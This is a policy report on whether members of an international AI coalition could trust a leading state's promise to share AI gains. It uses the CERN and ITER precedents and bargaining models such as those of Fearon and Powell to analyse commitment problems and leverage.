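# Whether members of an AI coalition could trust a promise to share the gains once one of them holds a decisive lead

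## What would members be promised, and what is a decisive lead?

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would have a coalition of countries build it together, or under common rules, and divide the gains. In most of these proposals, one member, usually the United States, would control the most capable systems. This member (the leader) would also hold the gains at first, while the other members (its partners) would contribute now and receive their share later. If the leader had by then pulled so far ahead that nobody could force it to share, the partners could rely only on its promise.

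### What partners would give and get

Partners can contribute a lot to a coalition. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and some of the chain's main bottlenecks are outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that can produce the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools needed to make them. Partners could also provide money and scientists, and refrain from building rival systems. William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would have members stop training frontier models outside the joint project. The plan defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as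 AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Stopping in return for a promise is risky, because a country that has closed its own programme falls further behind for as long as it stays closed.

In return, the leader would promise some mix of money, access and a say in decisions. These promises can fail in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

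Members could be promised money as dividends on shares in the project, aid to governments, or cash paid directly to foreign citizens. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the United States might use gains from AI as bargaining chips, Michel Justen suggests that payments could be fixed sums or a percentage of the profits of some AI-driven index. A partner keeps the payments it has already received, but future payments depend on the leader keeping its promise.

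Access means use of the leader's models, or of the computing power that runs them. The leader could control this access by offering models one to three generations behind its best, slowing them down, filtering their answers or monitoring how the partner uses them. If the partner connects remotely to the leader's machines, the leader can also cut off access at any time, which is why Justen thinks that revocable benefits need more credibility than cash does. Current American advice already combines access with controls. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recommends that the United States keep developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes it in computing power.

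A say in decisions could range from a place on an ethics working group to a vote on whether to release a model. A vote is worth something as long as the leader will carry out decisions it voted against.

### The proposals, and why a leader would share at all

*Chips for Peace* is the fullest plan for a coalition that has no single joint laboratory. Its members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, to share the benefits of safe systems widely, and to keep non-members from undermining the first two. Members could enforce these commitments through their control over chips, because expelling a state that broke the rules would cut it off from the hardware. O'Keefe lists several ways to share the benefits: subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe also wants the recipients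 to take the lead in saying what they would find attractive.

Other proposals pool more. MacAskill's plan would give members equity and votes according to what they invest. This is a form of contribution-proportional sharing, which divides costs, contracts, votes or gains by what each member put in. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to corporations and encourage people worldwide to own shares in them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two main rivals to back one laboratory together.

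*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a survey by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the motives for sharing into three groups. Some people want AI to speed up growth in poorer countries and reduce the harm to workers whose jobs it automates. Others care about technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit. The third group of motives is geopolitical. A frontier state might share to persuade others to adopt safety standards, to improve collective defences against cyberattacks or pandemics, to win allies for its export controls, or to make losing the AI race less frightening. A state that expects a decent share of the winner's gains may do better by cutting its own investment and waiting for that share than by competing in a race it will probably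 lose. But this holds only if the state believes the offer. Some kinds of sharing may also have the opposite effect. In some models of AI competition, giving a lagging state technology that narrows the gap can lead it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

A government's motive for sharing affects how long it is likely to keep sharing. One that wants to reduce poverty still has that reason after it has won, while one that shares in return for export controls or restraint has a reason only as long as it needs them. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege, and that countries that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had offered them anything.

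In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect sharing to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually have not received the resulting pandemic products in exchange.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives others money, services or access without much changing who has power over whom, from power-sharing, which gives them capabilities or decision rights that reduce the giver's relative power. Monitored access to an American model is benefit-sharing. Power-sharing includes giving a partner a veto over the release of new systems, or handing over the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let the partner run and alter the model on its own machines.

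The line between benefits and power is blurry, as Justen admits. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a large enough payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power, presumably because the recipient can use it to buy chips and weapons and hire engineers. A role in decision-making also starts to look like power once it carries real authority.

Sharing benefits may be enough to secure small sacrifices, but Justen doubts that it is enough for large ones. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might well fear that the United States would later break its promise, keep complete control of the technology and leave China with little to show for having stopped. Power-sharing addresses that fear because it leaves the weaker side with leverage, which here means the loss that a partner can still impose on a leader that breaks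 its promise.

Leaders have an understandable reason to prefer benefits, as *Chips for Peace* shows. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might take computing power and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them, so he wants benefits that are robust to the recipient's defection. The easiest way to achieve this is to give only what the leader can withdraw, but then the recipient has no protection if the leader defects. O'Keefe does want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" in export controls, but his warning about the design of benefits concerns only recipients who leave.

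### Leads and promises

According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it in slightly less dramatic terms, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This report uses "decisive lead" for both, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough for its holder to get its way against everyone else.

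Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use such a lead to destroy them. A promise to a partner differs because it obliges the leader to keep sharing the gains as well as to refrain from attack, but the same terms apply to both. A commitment is a pledge about future action, and it is credible if others believe that the promiser will keep it. The two good reasons to believe this are that keeping the promise will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes, or that breaking it will be impossible.

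Many promises fail on the first ground because they are worth making now but will not be worth keeping when they fall due, a problem economists call time-inconsistency. Before the chips arrive, a leader gains by promising a share of the profits. Once it has the chips and the systems built on them, and no longer needs its partners, sharing the profits only costs it money. A more emphatic promise does not help, because a leader that meant to cheat would make it too. Patell and Guest describe this strategy for an aggressive state, which could feign restraint, wait for its lead and then renege.

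### Whether AI could give anyone a decisive lead

People who think a decisive lead is possible usually start from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress speeds up sharply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of their statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, finds it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that a state with a strategic monopoly on AI could "reshape world affairs on its own terms". Forethought gives the fullest list of what the winner might do, including automating nearly the whole economy, raising an army very quickly and disarming other powers without bloodshed. It calls this speculative, and thinks the outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little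 it relies on outsiders. The last condition matters to the leader's partners because they are among the outsiders whose help might no longer be needed.

The main military objection to the idea of a decisive lead is that nuclear weapons would still deter the leader. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued this in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down the missiles it launched. Submarines alone make destroying every weapon very hard, because seawater blocks radar and a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous. Rivals would also respond with decoys, jamming and quieter boats, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike. Even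 a clear technological lead may not give a state political control. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, and it later lost to far weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, attack is cheaper than defence. If AI does most of the design and engineering and cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper. These prices are illustrative, not forecasts. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s a state well ahead in AI could afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Much then depends on timing, as Winter-Levy also accepts. If AI produces military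 advantage faster than rivals can adapt, there will be dangerous periods, though he expects bureaucracy and the lack of any test to slow the leader even then.

Another objection is that leads do not last. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson grant that self-improving AI could compound a lead, but only if the returns are exponential, and they expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck first. In the simulations in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), however, early advantages sometimes fade as technology spreads and sometimes compound into extreme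 dominance. They can compound even without self-improving AI, because using the systems generates data for building better ones, and profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot match.

Together, the doubters make a fairly strong case that the United States could not simply dictate to China or Russia, at least if AI progress stays gradual, but their arguments apply much less to partners. Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival and territory. Of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons, and Britain would not threaten nuclear war over an unpaid share of the gains. Catching up is possible only for countries still developing their own AI, and some of these coalitions would require partners to stop. An American lead too small to coerce China might therefore still let the United States ignore a partner such as Canada. One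 exception that Arbel and Tokson make to their own argument does favour partners. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is one of the few technologies in which a lead has lasted for decades, and the Netherlands holds that lead.

### Why the fear matters even if the lead never comes

A partner has to decide whether to join long before anyone knows whether AI will give the leader a decisive lead. In an invented example, a partner puts in 10. It gets back 11 if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and is promised a share worth 200 if the leader gains a decisive lead, which has a one-in-ten chance. If the leader would keep its word in both cases, the partner can expect 29.9. If the leader would pay nothing once it had a decisive lead, the partner can expect 9.9, which is less than it put in. The risk of a broken promise can therefore make joining a bad deal even when the partner considers a decisive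 lead unlikely, because most of the promised gain comes from the case where the promise is weakest.

Patell and Guest fear that adversaries outside the coalition could start a preventive war if they expect the United States to gain a decisive lead, whether or not such a lead is technically possible. They are more hopeful about adversaries who doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would abuse one, because each doubt reduces the reassurance needed. The same should be true of partners, who need only enough confidence to make joining worthwhile.

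Justen lists the usual ways of supplying that confidence, including a record of kept promises, international inspection, ratified treaties and agreements that proceed in small, reversible steps. Justen concedes that these tools may stop working late in AI development. Other states may refuse deals they would otherwise want if they believe the United States could break its commitments with little or no consequence, even if that belief is false. Justen calls the problem of keeping commitments credible near a decisive lead "a formidable one" and leaves it outside the scope of the post.

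## Why has sharing by contribution held up at CERN and ITER?

CERN and ITER are the obvious precedents for a coalition that divides costs by a formula and shares the results. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954. ITER is an experimental reactor that seven members are building in southern France to test whether nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could run power stations. Neither project has broken up over who gets the results, although the United States left ITER for several years and both projects had to decide what to do about Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But much of this success depends on features of physics research that advanced AI may lack.

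### What members divide and what they all receive

CERN's members divide costs by ability to pay. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, each member pays according to its average net national income over three recent years, and the members reset the scale every three years. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so larger contributors do not get more access to them. Members would get money back in proportion to their contributions only if CERN, or one of its programmes, shut down with a surplus.

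ITER comes closer to sharing in proportion to contribution. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, Europe pays 45.6 percent of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1 percent each. Members deliver about nine-tenths of these contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member therefore pays its share mostly by hiring its own companies, which gain orders and experience even if the reactor falls short of its goals.

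According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the US Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring that the share of ITER's high-technology parts made in America be at least proportionate to what the country pays. The law also bars American payments for cost overruns on parts made elsewhere. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) lists more than 800 contributing companies in 46 states, which presumably helps the project win funding in Congress.

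Under the ITER Agreement, which appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), a member's vote also reflects its contribution, and staff posts should be adequately distributed on the same basis. But members must agree unanimously on the total budget, changes to the cost shares, new members and the choice of director-general, so Europe cannot use its larger vote to make India pay more.

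ITER shares results under a different rule. US ITER says the United States covers about 9 percent of construction costs and 13 percent of operating costs and receives 100 percent of the science in return. That is accurate for research, because any member that makes an invention while working on ITER must give the others an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in publicly sponsored fusion research. Commercial rights are weaker. The inventor must license the others for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else, but it can charge them. If a component relies on trade secrets that its maker already had, the member only has to make its best efforts to license those secrets or sell the others the same item.

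CERN and ITER divide exhaustible resources, such as money and work, among their members and give every member the knowledge, which can be shared without being used up. Unlike the satellite organisation Intelsat, neither has had to divide revenue from customers.

### What keeps the bargain going

A member would gain very little by keeping CERN's results from the others. A paper is just as useful to physicists in Germany after physicists in Portugal have read it, a property economists call non-rivalry. Secrecy or patents could still shut people out, so it matters that results are published or licensed irrevocably, because nobody can then take them back. But two teams cannot run different experiments on the same machine at once, so Congress asked for an "equitable share" of ITER's experiments as well as full access to the data.

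It also helps that no member holds the results first and then has to hand them over. They come from an international organisation whose staff may not take instructions from any government. Europe has the strongest physical position at ITER because the reactor is in France, but the European Commission's text of the agreement allows every member except the host to withdraw eventually. The member that could most easily take the reactor for itself therefore has the least freedom to leave. Most proposals for an AI coalition would do roughly the opposite and leave the best systems with the leader.

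Members have also held back because there has been little worth seizing. When the United States returned to ITER, President Bush (2003) said in his *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration* that he expected commercial fusion "by the middle of this century". ITER will not supply electricity. Its early schedule had experiments starting in 2020, but the Congressional Research Service now gives 2039 as the date for full operation. Until then, a member that broke away would gain some engineering knowledge, much of which it already has a right to use, and would lose its place in the experiments.

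This condition may be weakening. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 45 companies developing commercial fusion, 25 of them in the United States. In an industry survey, 70 percent of companies expected fusion to supply the grid by the end of 2035, before ITER is fully running. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, describes a national strategy to commercialise fusion on "the most rapid, responsible timeline in history".

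The American contribution to ITER is shrinking. It fell from $200 million in the 2025 financial year to $170.7 million in 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $77.5 million for 2027, with no cash for the ITER Organization. The same request would raise spending on partnerships with private fusion companies from $100 million to $135 million. The department is reassessing how ITER fits into American strategy, and had already said so in its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*.

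This may be a case of a powerful member turning to its own programme as fusion power comes closer, which is what partners in an AI coalition would fear. ITER's delays and overruns are an equally plausible explanation, since they would give the United States reason to spend less even if it had no hope of winning a fusion race. Some American advisers still support the project, and in 2024 a federal advisory panel rated ITER "absolutely central" to fusion research. The United States also has not tried to deny other members the results.

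Members keep some leverage because they pay in instalments. At CERN, a state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the total it owed for the current year and the year before, and two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Each state needs the others' cooperation, and they need its next payment, so both sides have something to withhold (game theorists call this a repeated game).

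ITER clearly shows that members can withhold money, but it gives much less evidence that withholding it protects anyone. In December 2007, two months after the ITER Agreement came into force, Congress cut a planned American contribution of $160 million. The Congressional Research Service puts that year's American budget for ITER at $37 million in 2023 prices, compared with $90 million the year before and $180 million the year after. Congress was not punishing a partner for breaking a promise, and the other members had to cope with the shortfall.

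ITER's members will soon need one another's consent again. Their agreement took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down unless the host state agrees to a shorter period. Shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to reach full operation. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but only if they all agree by 2036, six years before it expires. Any one of them could therefore block the years in which the experiments are expected to produce results.

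ITER's members also depend on each other because they split the construction work. The United States, for example, is supplying the central solenoid, the large magnet at the centre of the reactor. No member can run the experiments with only its own parts. This protects each member but slows the project. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of partners responsible for different components among the causes of ITER's delays.

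Finally, neither project seems likely to produce anything that would let one member dominate the rest. CERN is barred from military work, and ITER's members may use the technology they receive only for peaceful purposes. These bans are easy to keep when breaking them would bring no great advantage. But both treaties also limit sharing. CERN's members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, and ITER's members need not transfer technology contrary to their own export controls. If either project made a discovery of great military value, these exceptions would give a government grounds to withhold at least some of what it knew. An AI coalition that copied them could lose much of its sharing when partners most needed it.

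### The American departure and return

The United States joined the European Union, Japan and Russia in designing ITER during the 1990s. By the end of the engineering design phase in 1998, the projected cost had passed $8 billion, and members of both appropriations committees in Congress had doubts about continuing. *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (American Institute of Physics, 2003) dates the US withdrawal to 1998 and attributes it to concerns about cost and management. *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (Physics World, 2003) gives the date as 1999, perhaps because the departure took time to complete.

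The other three carried on. The partners had postponed construction while they looked for savings, and by 2003 the price was about $5 billion. Canada had offered a site near Toronto. AIP reported that the leaders of the House Science Committee urged the energy secretary to reconsider, warning that "we may lose the chance to join as a partner". On 30 January 2003 the Bush administration announced that the United States would rejoin the negotiations. The United States eventually took the same 9.1 percent share of construction as five of the other members.

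This episode is good evidence that a project can survive the departure of a powerful member, and that the member can return without a severe penalty. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. The United States left before construction began, so it missed several years of redesign and bargaining but no experiments. The remaining partners still had the engineering design. If a country left an AI coalition for five years, the others might no longer need it when it returned.

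The agreement that ITER's members signed in 2006 makes leaving harder. No member could give notice until October 2017, when the agreement had been in force for ten years, and a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the following financial year. A member that leaves must still pay its share of construction, and one that leaves once the reactor is operating must also help pay for decommissioning. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States will contribute $6.5 billion in total, of which it had provided a little over $2.9 billion by 2023.

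Collecting the rest could be difficult. If consultation and mediation fail, ITER's members go to arbitration only if the parties to the dispute agree to it. CERN's members must take unresolved disputes about their convention to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method. The licences are a stronger protection because they remain valid after a withdrawal. The partners could keep using the inventions of a member that had left, and the departing member could keep using theirs. This works because the partners already have the knowledge. Such a licence would be much less useful to an AI partner that had only used the leader's models through the leader's servers.

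### Why Russia lost its place at CERN but kept it at ITER

Russia was never a full member of CERN. The laboratory first formalised cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1967, and further agreements followed in 1993 and 2019 (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024). CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023, it announced that it would let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The agreement would have renewed automatically for five years unless either side gave six months' written notice.

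The break had exceptions. Scientists of Russian nationality could stay if they had an affiliation elsewhere, and Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports another for one nuclear physics laboratory. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", but Russia had no vote to cast against it.

Russia remains a full member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for Brussels, which treats fusion as a strategic priority and still relies on Russian expertise and technology. In December 2026, ITER's deputy director-general for science, Alain Bécoulet, ruled out continuing without Russia in remarks to the news agency TASS, reported in the Russian online newspaper Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026).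 The expected deliveries he listed were parts of the reactor's inner wall and of the divertor (the component that takes the most heat from the plasma), gyrotrons (devices that help heat the plasma), and diagnostic systems. He said the project would stop if they did not arrive.

Bécoulet was speaking at a Russian science congress in St Petersburg, so he had good reason to be polite about his hosts. Other countries might also be able to make replacements for the Russian parts, given enough money and several more years. Even so, ITER does depend on those parts, which makes expelling Russia expensive.

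It is harder to say how much Russia's supply of parts explains the different outcomes, because the two cases also differ in law. CERN only had to let an agreement with an outsider lapse. The ITER Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, so the others might have been stuck with Russia even if it supplied only cash. Timing matters too, since CERN's main collider was already running, while ITER is still waiting for some of its Russian parts. Russia's leverage should shrink as it delivers them, apart from any replacements and repairs the reactor needs later. Partners that supply chips to an AI leader would face a similar problem if the leader could stockpile enough of them.

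### Which conditions would hold for advanced AI

The table applies these conditions to an AI coalition with a single leader.

| Condition | Evidence from CERN and ITER | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many members can use the results at once | CERN publishes its results; ITER's members license inventions to one another for research | **Disputed.** Copying a model costs little, but running it takes scarce chips, and a military advantage is worth less once others have it |
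| No member holds the results before the others | International staff run both projects; ITER's host may not withdraw | **Would not hold** if the leader keeps the systems; a jointly controlled laboratory might restore it |
| The payoff is decades away | ITER expects full operation in 2039 and will not supply electricity | **Would not hold.** Companies already sell AI, and gains could grow quickly |
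| Members contribute in instalments that they can withhold | CERN's members lose their vote over arrears; Congress cut ITER's money in 2007 | **Disputed.** It works while the leader needs more chips, money or staff, and may fail once it has enough |
| Some parts come from only one member | ITER still needs Russian components | **Would hold at first**, because of Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips; how long it would last is uncertain |
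| No result lets one member dominate | Both projects exclude military use, and neither promises a decisive advantage | **Disputed**, because experts disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive lead |

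## Why would a member that pulls ahead stop honouring the deal?

Members of CERN and ITER keep their bargains partly because each expects to need the others again. A member with a lead in AI could lose that expectation. A few simple models, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, show how this would happen and what might prevent it.

### Why cheating usually does not pay

Suppose a leader and its partners deal with each other once a year. The leader gets 3 each year that both sides keep their promises. If it takes its partners' contributions and keeps all the gains, it gets 5 that year. The partners then stop cooperating, and it gets only 1 in each later year.

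The leader's choice depends on how much it values the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is what a payment of 1 next year is worth today. A stream of 3 a year for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, while cheating is worth 5 now plus δ/(1 − δ) for the lean years that follow. The leader therefore keeps its promise if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A government will cooperate as long as it values next year at least half as much as this year, which is not a demanding standard.

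Now suppose the leader has a decisive lead, so its partners can no longer hurt it and cheating earns it 5 in every later year as well. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from honouring the deal for any discount factor δ, so the deal fails however patient the leader is.

This can happen without the leader dominating the world. If the leader would get a payoff of w each year after cheating, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 2/(5 − w). That minimum is 0.5 when w is 1, 0.67 when w is 2 and 0.8 when w is 2.5. Once w reaches 3, cooperation is impossible, because the leader does as well alone as it did with its partners. A country could reach that point while China and Russia were still able to deter it.

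Cooperation can also fail before the lead arrives. Suppose that each year the leader has some chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that neither this chance nor the 5 a year it would then take depends on its past behaviour. Good behaviour now benefits the leader later only if the lead has not yet arrived, so the leader in effect multiplies its discount factor by the yearly chance that no lead arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent yearly chance of a lead, the result is 0.81 and the deal holds. With a 50 percent chance, it is 0.45 and the leader cheats at once.

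### The largest share a leader would pay

A similar comparison gives the largest share that partners can count on. Let V be the total gains from AI, s the share promised to the partners, and C their leverage, meaning the loss they can still impose on the leader. The leader loses sV if it shares and C if it refuses. If it cares only about its own gains, it will share only if sV ≤ C, so the largest share partners can count on is C/V.

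| Situation | Gains (V) | Leverage (C) | Largest credible share | Cost of a 30 percent promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead | 100 | 40 | 40 percent | 30, so the leader pays |
| Gains grow, leverage does not | 1,000 | 40 | 4 percent | 300, so it refuses |
| Gains grow and leverage halves | 1,000 | 20 | 2 percent | 300, so it refuses |

The largest share the leader can credibly promise falls mainly because V grows. Even if the partners kept all their leverage, a tenfold rise in the gains would cut it from 40 percent to 4 percent. The leader would hand over at most C, however rich it becomes.

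The formula does not include what each partner originally contributed. A partner that supplied half the project's chips and one that supplied none can expect the same payment if neither can now hurt the leader. This is a serious problem for a deal that shares gains in proportion to contributions, because past contributions protect a partner only if they leave it with something the leader still needs.

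Partners' leverage could include chips, staff, markets, data centres and the threat to leave. A leader with a large stock of chips, its own factories and AI systems that do the work of foreign engineers would lose less if its partners withheld these things. C should include only punishments that partners would actually carry out. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines to the United States, for example, ASML would lose a major customer, and the Dutch government might decide that an unpaid share of AI profits was not worth that loss.

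### Losing ground a slice at a time

The formula treats a broken promise as a single event, but a leader could also pay slightly less each year. Partners that would cut off its chip supply if it stopped paying altogether might not do so over a shortfall of 1 percent.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this sort of erosion with two states that divide territory. Territory makes a state stronger, so the division in one round sets each side's chance of winning a war in the next. In every round one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War harms both sides and eliminates the loser. Neither side can bind itself to future divisions, but both know each other's strength and how much war would harm each of them, and neither likes to gamble. The states can divide territory into slices of any size, and the chance of winning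 changes smoothly with the amount held.

Fearon proved that under these assumptions the states never fight. The proposer offers a division that the other state is only just willing to accept, which often means taking a small slice in each round. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the other state's cost of war. If δ is 0.9, holding all the territory for ever is worth 10. If war costs 1, the proposer takes 1 percent of the territory in each round, and a state that started with half has nothing left after about 50 rounds. If territory had no effect on military strength, the same state would give up 10 percent at the start and keep the remaining 40 percent for good.

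Fearon found that if small gains in territory greatly improve the odds of victory, a state that starts well behind ends up with little or nothing. If small gains matter less, concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division. These results hold for many bargaining procedures, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction and both sides can choose to fight in any round.

An AI coalition resembles the harsher case if a small advantage in computing power or algorithms compounds into a large one. A partner that closes its own frontier programme loses the value of that programme and also strengthens the leader's position in every later negotiation. The leader could then ask for a revision every year or two without ever openly breaking the agreement, and its partners might accept each one because a rupture would hurt them more.

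The comparison with a coalition has limits, because an unhappy partner would leave or withhold supplies rather than go to war. But Fearon suggests that the same problem could arise between firms dividing a market or parties designing an electoral system, so the argument does not depend on military force.

### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

Small concessions can prevent war only if power shifts gradually. Fearon also considered a state that would gain a sudden military advantage by crossing a line such as a river. If that state would rather fight than accept the current division, its opponent may refuse even a small concession because it could not trust a promise not to exploit the advantage. War can then follow even though both states would prefer a lasting settlement.

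In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in a state's chance of winning can cause war if the states are patient enough. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that this depends on treating war as a one-off loss, which is negligible compared with benefits that continue forever. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. If d is a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. Small shifts in power are therefore less dangerous than Fearon's result suggests, but a decisive lead in AI would not be a small shift.

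Powell also derived a more general condition, using a model in which two sides share a yearly flow of benefits. Each knows the other's strength, but neither can commit to future divisions. Either can use its power to lock in a share, but this destroys some of the benefits. Their relative power changes over time, and bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides gain by avoiding a fight.

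Suppose a coalition's benefits are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. A partner could secure 4 by leaving now with its chips and engineers, and the leader could secure 3 on its own, so splitting up would waste 3. But next year the leader will be able to secure 9 without the partner. The most it can credibly offer today is this year's entire benefit, worth 1, plus the 1 left for the partner from next year on, worth 0.9 now. That makes 1.9, so the partner does better to leave with 4. If the leader could secure only 6 next year, it could credibly offer 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, and the partner would stay.

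In this example, the partner breaks up the coalition before the leader has cheated anyone. Better information would not help, because the partner already knows what the leader will want to do. A well-intentioned leader whose lead is growing fast could lose its partners this way unless it found a way to limit its own future choices.

Paying more in advance is one possible solution. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) point out in *Bargaining and War*, a survey of such models, that an inability to commit need not cause a war if the two sides know each other's position and can make large enough payments. In the example above, an extra 2.1 up front would persuade the partner to stay. But a country can transfer only what it has, and most of the gains from advanced AI lie in the future. The United States could borrow against them, but lenders would have to share its optimism, and so would the taxpayers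 who would owe the money if the gains never came.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Sharing is easier to agree on while the winner is still unknown. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the United States and China making a binding agreement before either develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whichever country developed it first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share.

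The argument relies on diminishing returns: the first billion dollars does a country more good than the hundredth. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose a country has 1 whatever happens and the prize is 100. An agreement that guarantees it 20 gives it a utility of ln 21, or 3.04, while a one-in-five chance of the whole prize gives it an average of only 0.92. Once it has won, keeping everything gives it 4.62, while handing over 80 as agreed gives it 3.04. The country now prefers to break the agreement it was eager to sign, even though its tastes have not changed.

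An early agreement therefore still needs something to bind the winner, and members of an AI coalition may be able to predict who that will be. By the same calculation, a country with a 90 percent chance of winning would want a guaranteed share of about 63 percent before it gave up that chance. It might still agree to share, but on terms that reflected its expected victory. The Netherlands and other partners with no frontier programme have almost no chance of winning, so they have little to trade in this kind of insurance. They have to bargain with the chips, money or political support that the leader needs.

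MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the opportunity for agreement to close gradually. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could do so, those people will do more to keep that ability. A coalition should probably expect the same of its leader, and agree on how to divide the gains well before the leader is sure of its position.

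### A stronger leader, or a different one

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why reassurance given today might not last. They are writing about adversaries, but both reasons also apply to promises made to partners.

The "power shift" problem is that a commitment has to work in a future where the United States is far more powerful. Its behaviour while other countries can constrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. Penalties that look severe now could also become trivial after rapid economic growth. Patell and Guest's formal model gives a condition much like sV ≤ C, under which an aggressive country with a decisive lead keeps its commitment only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it.

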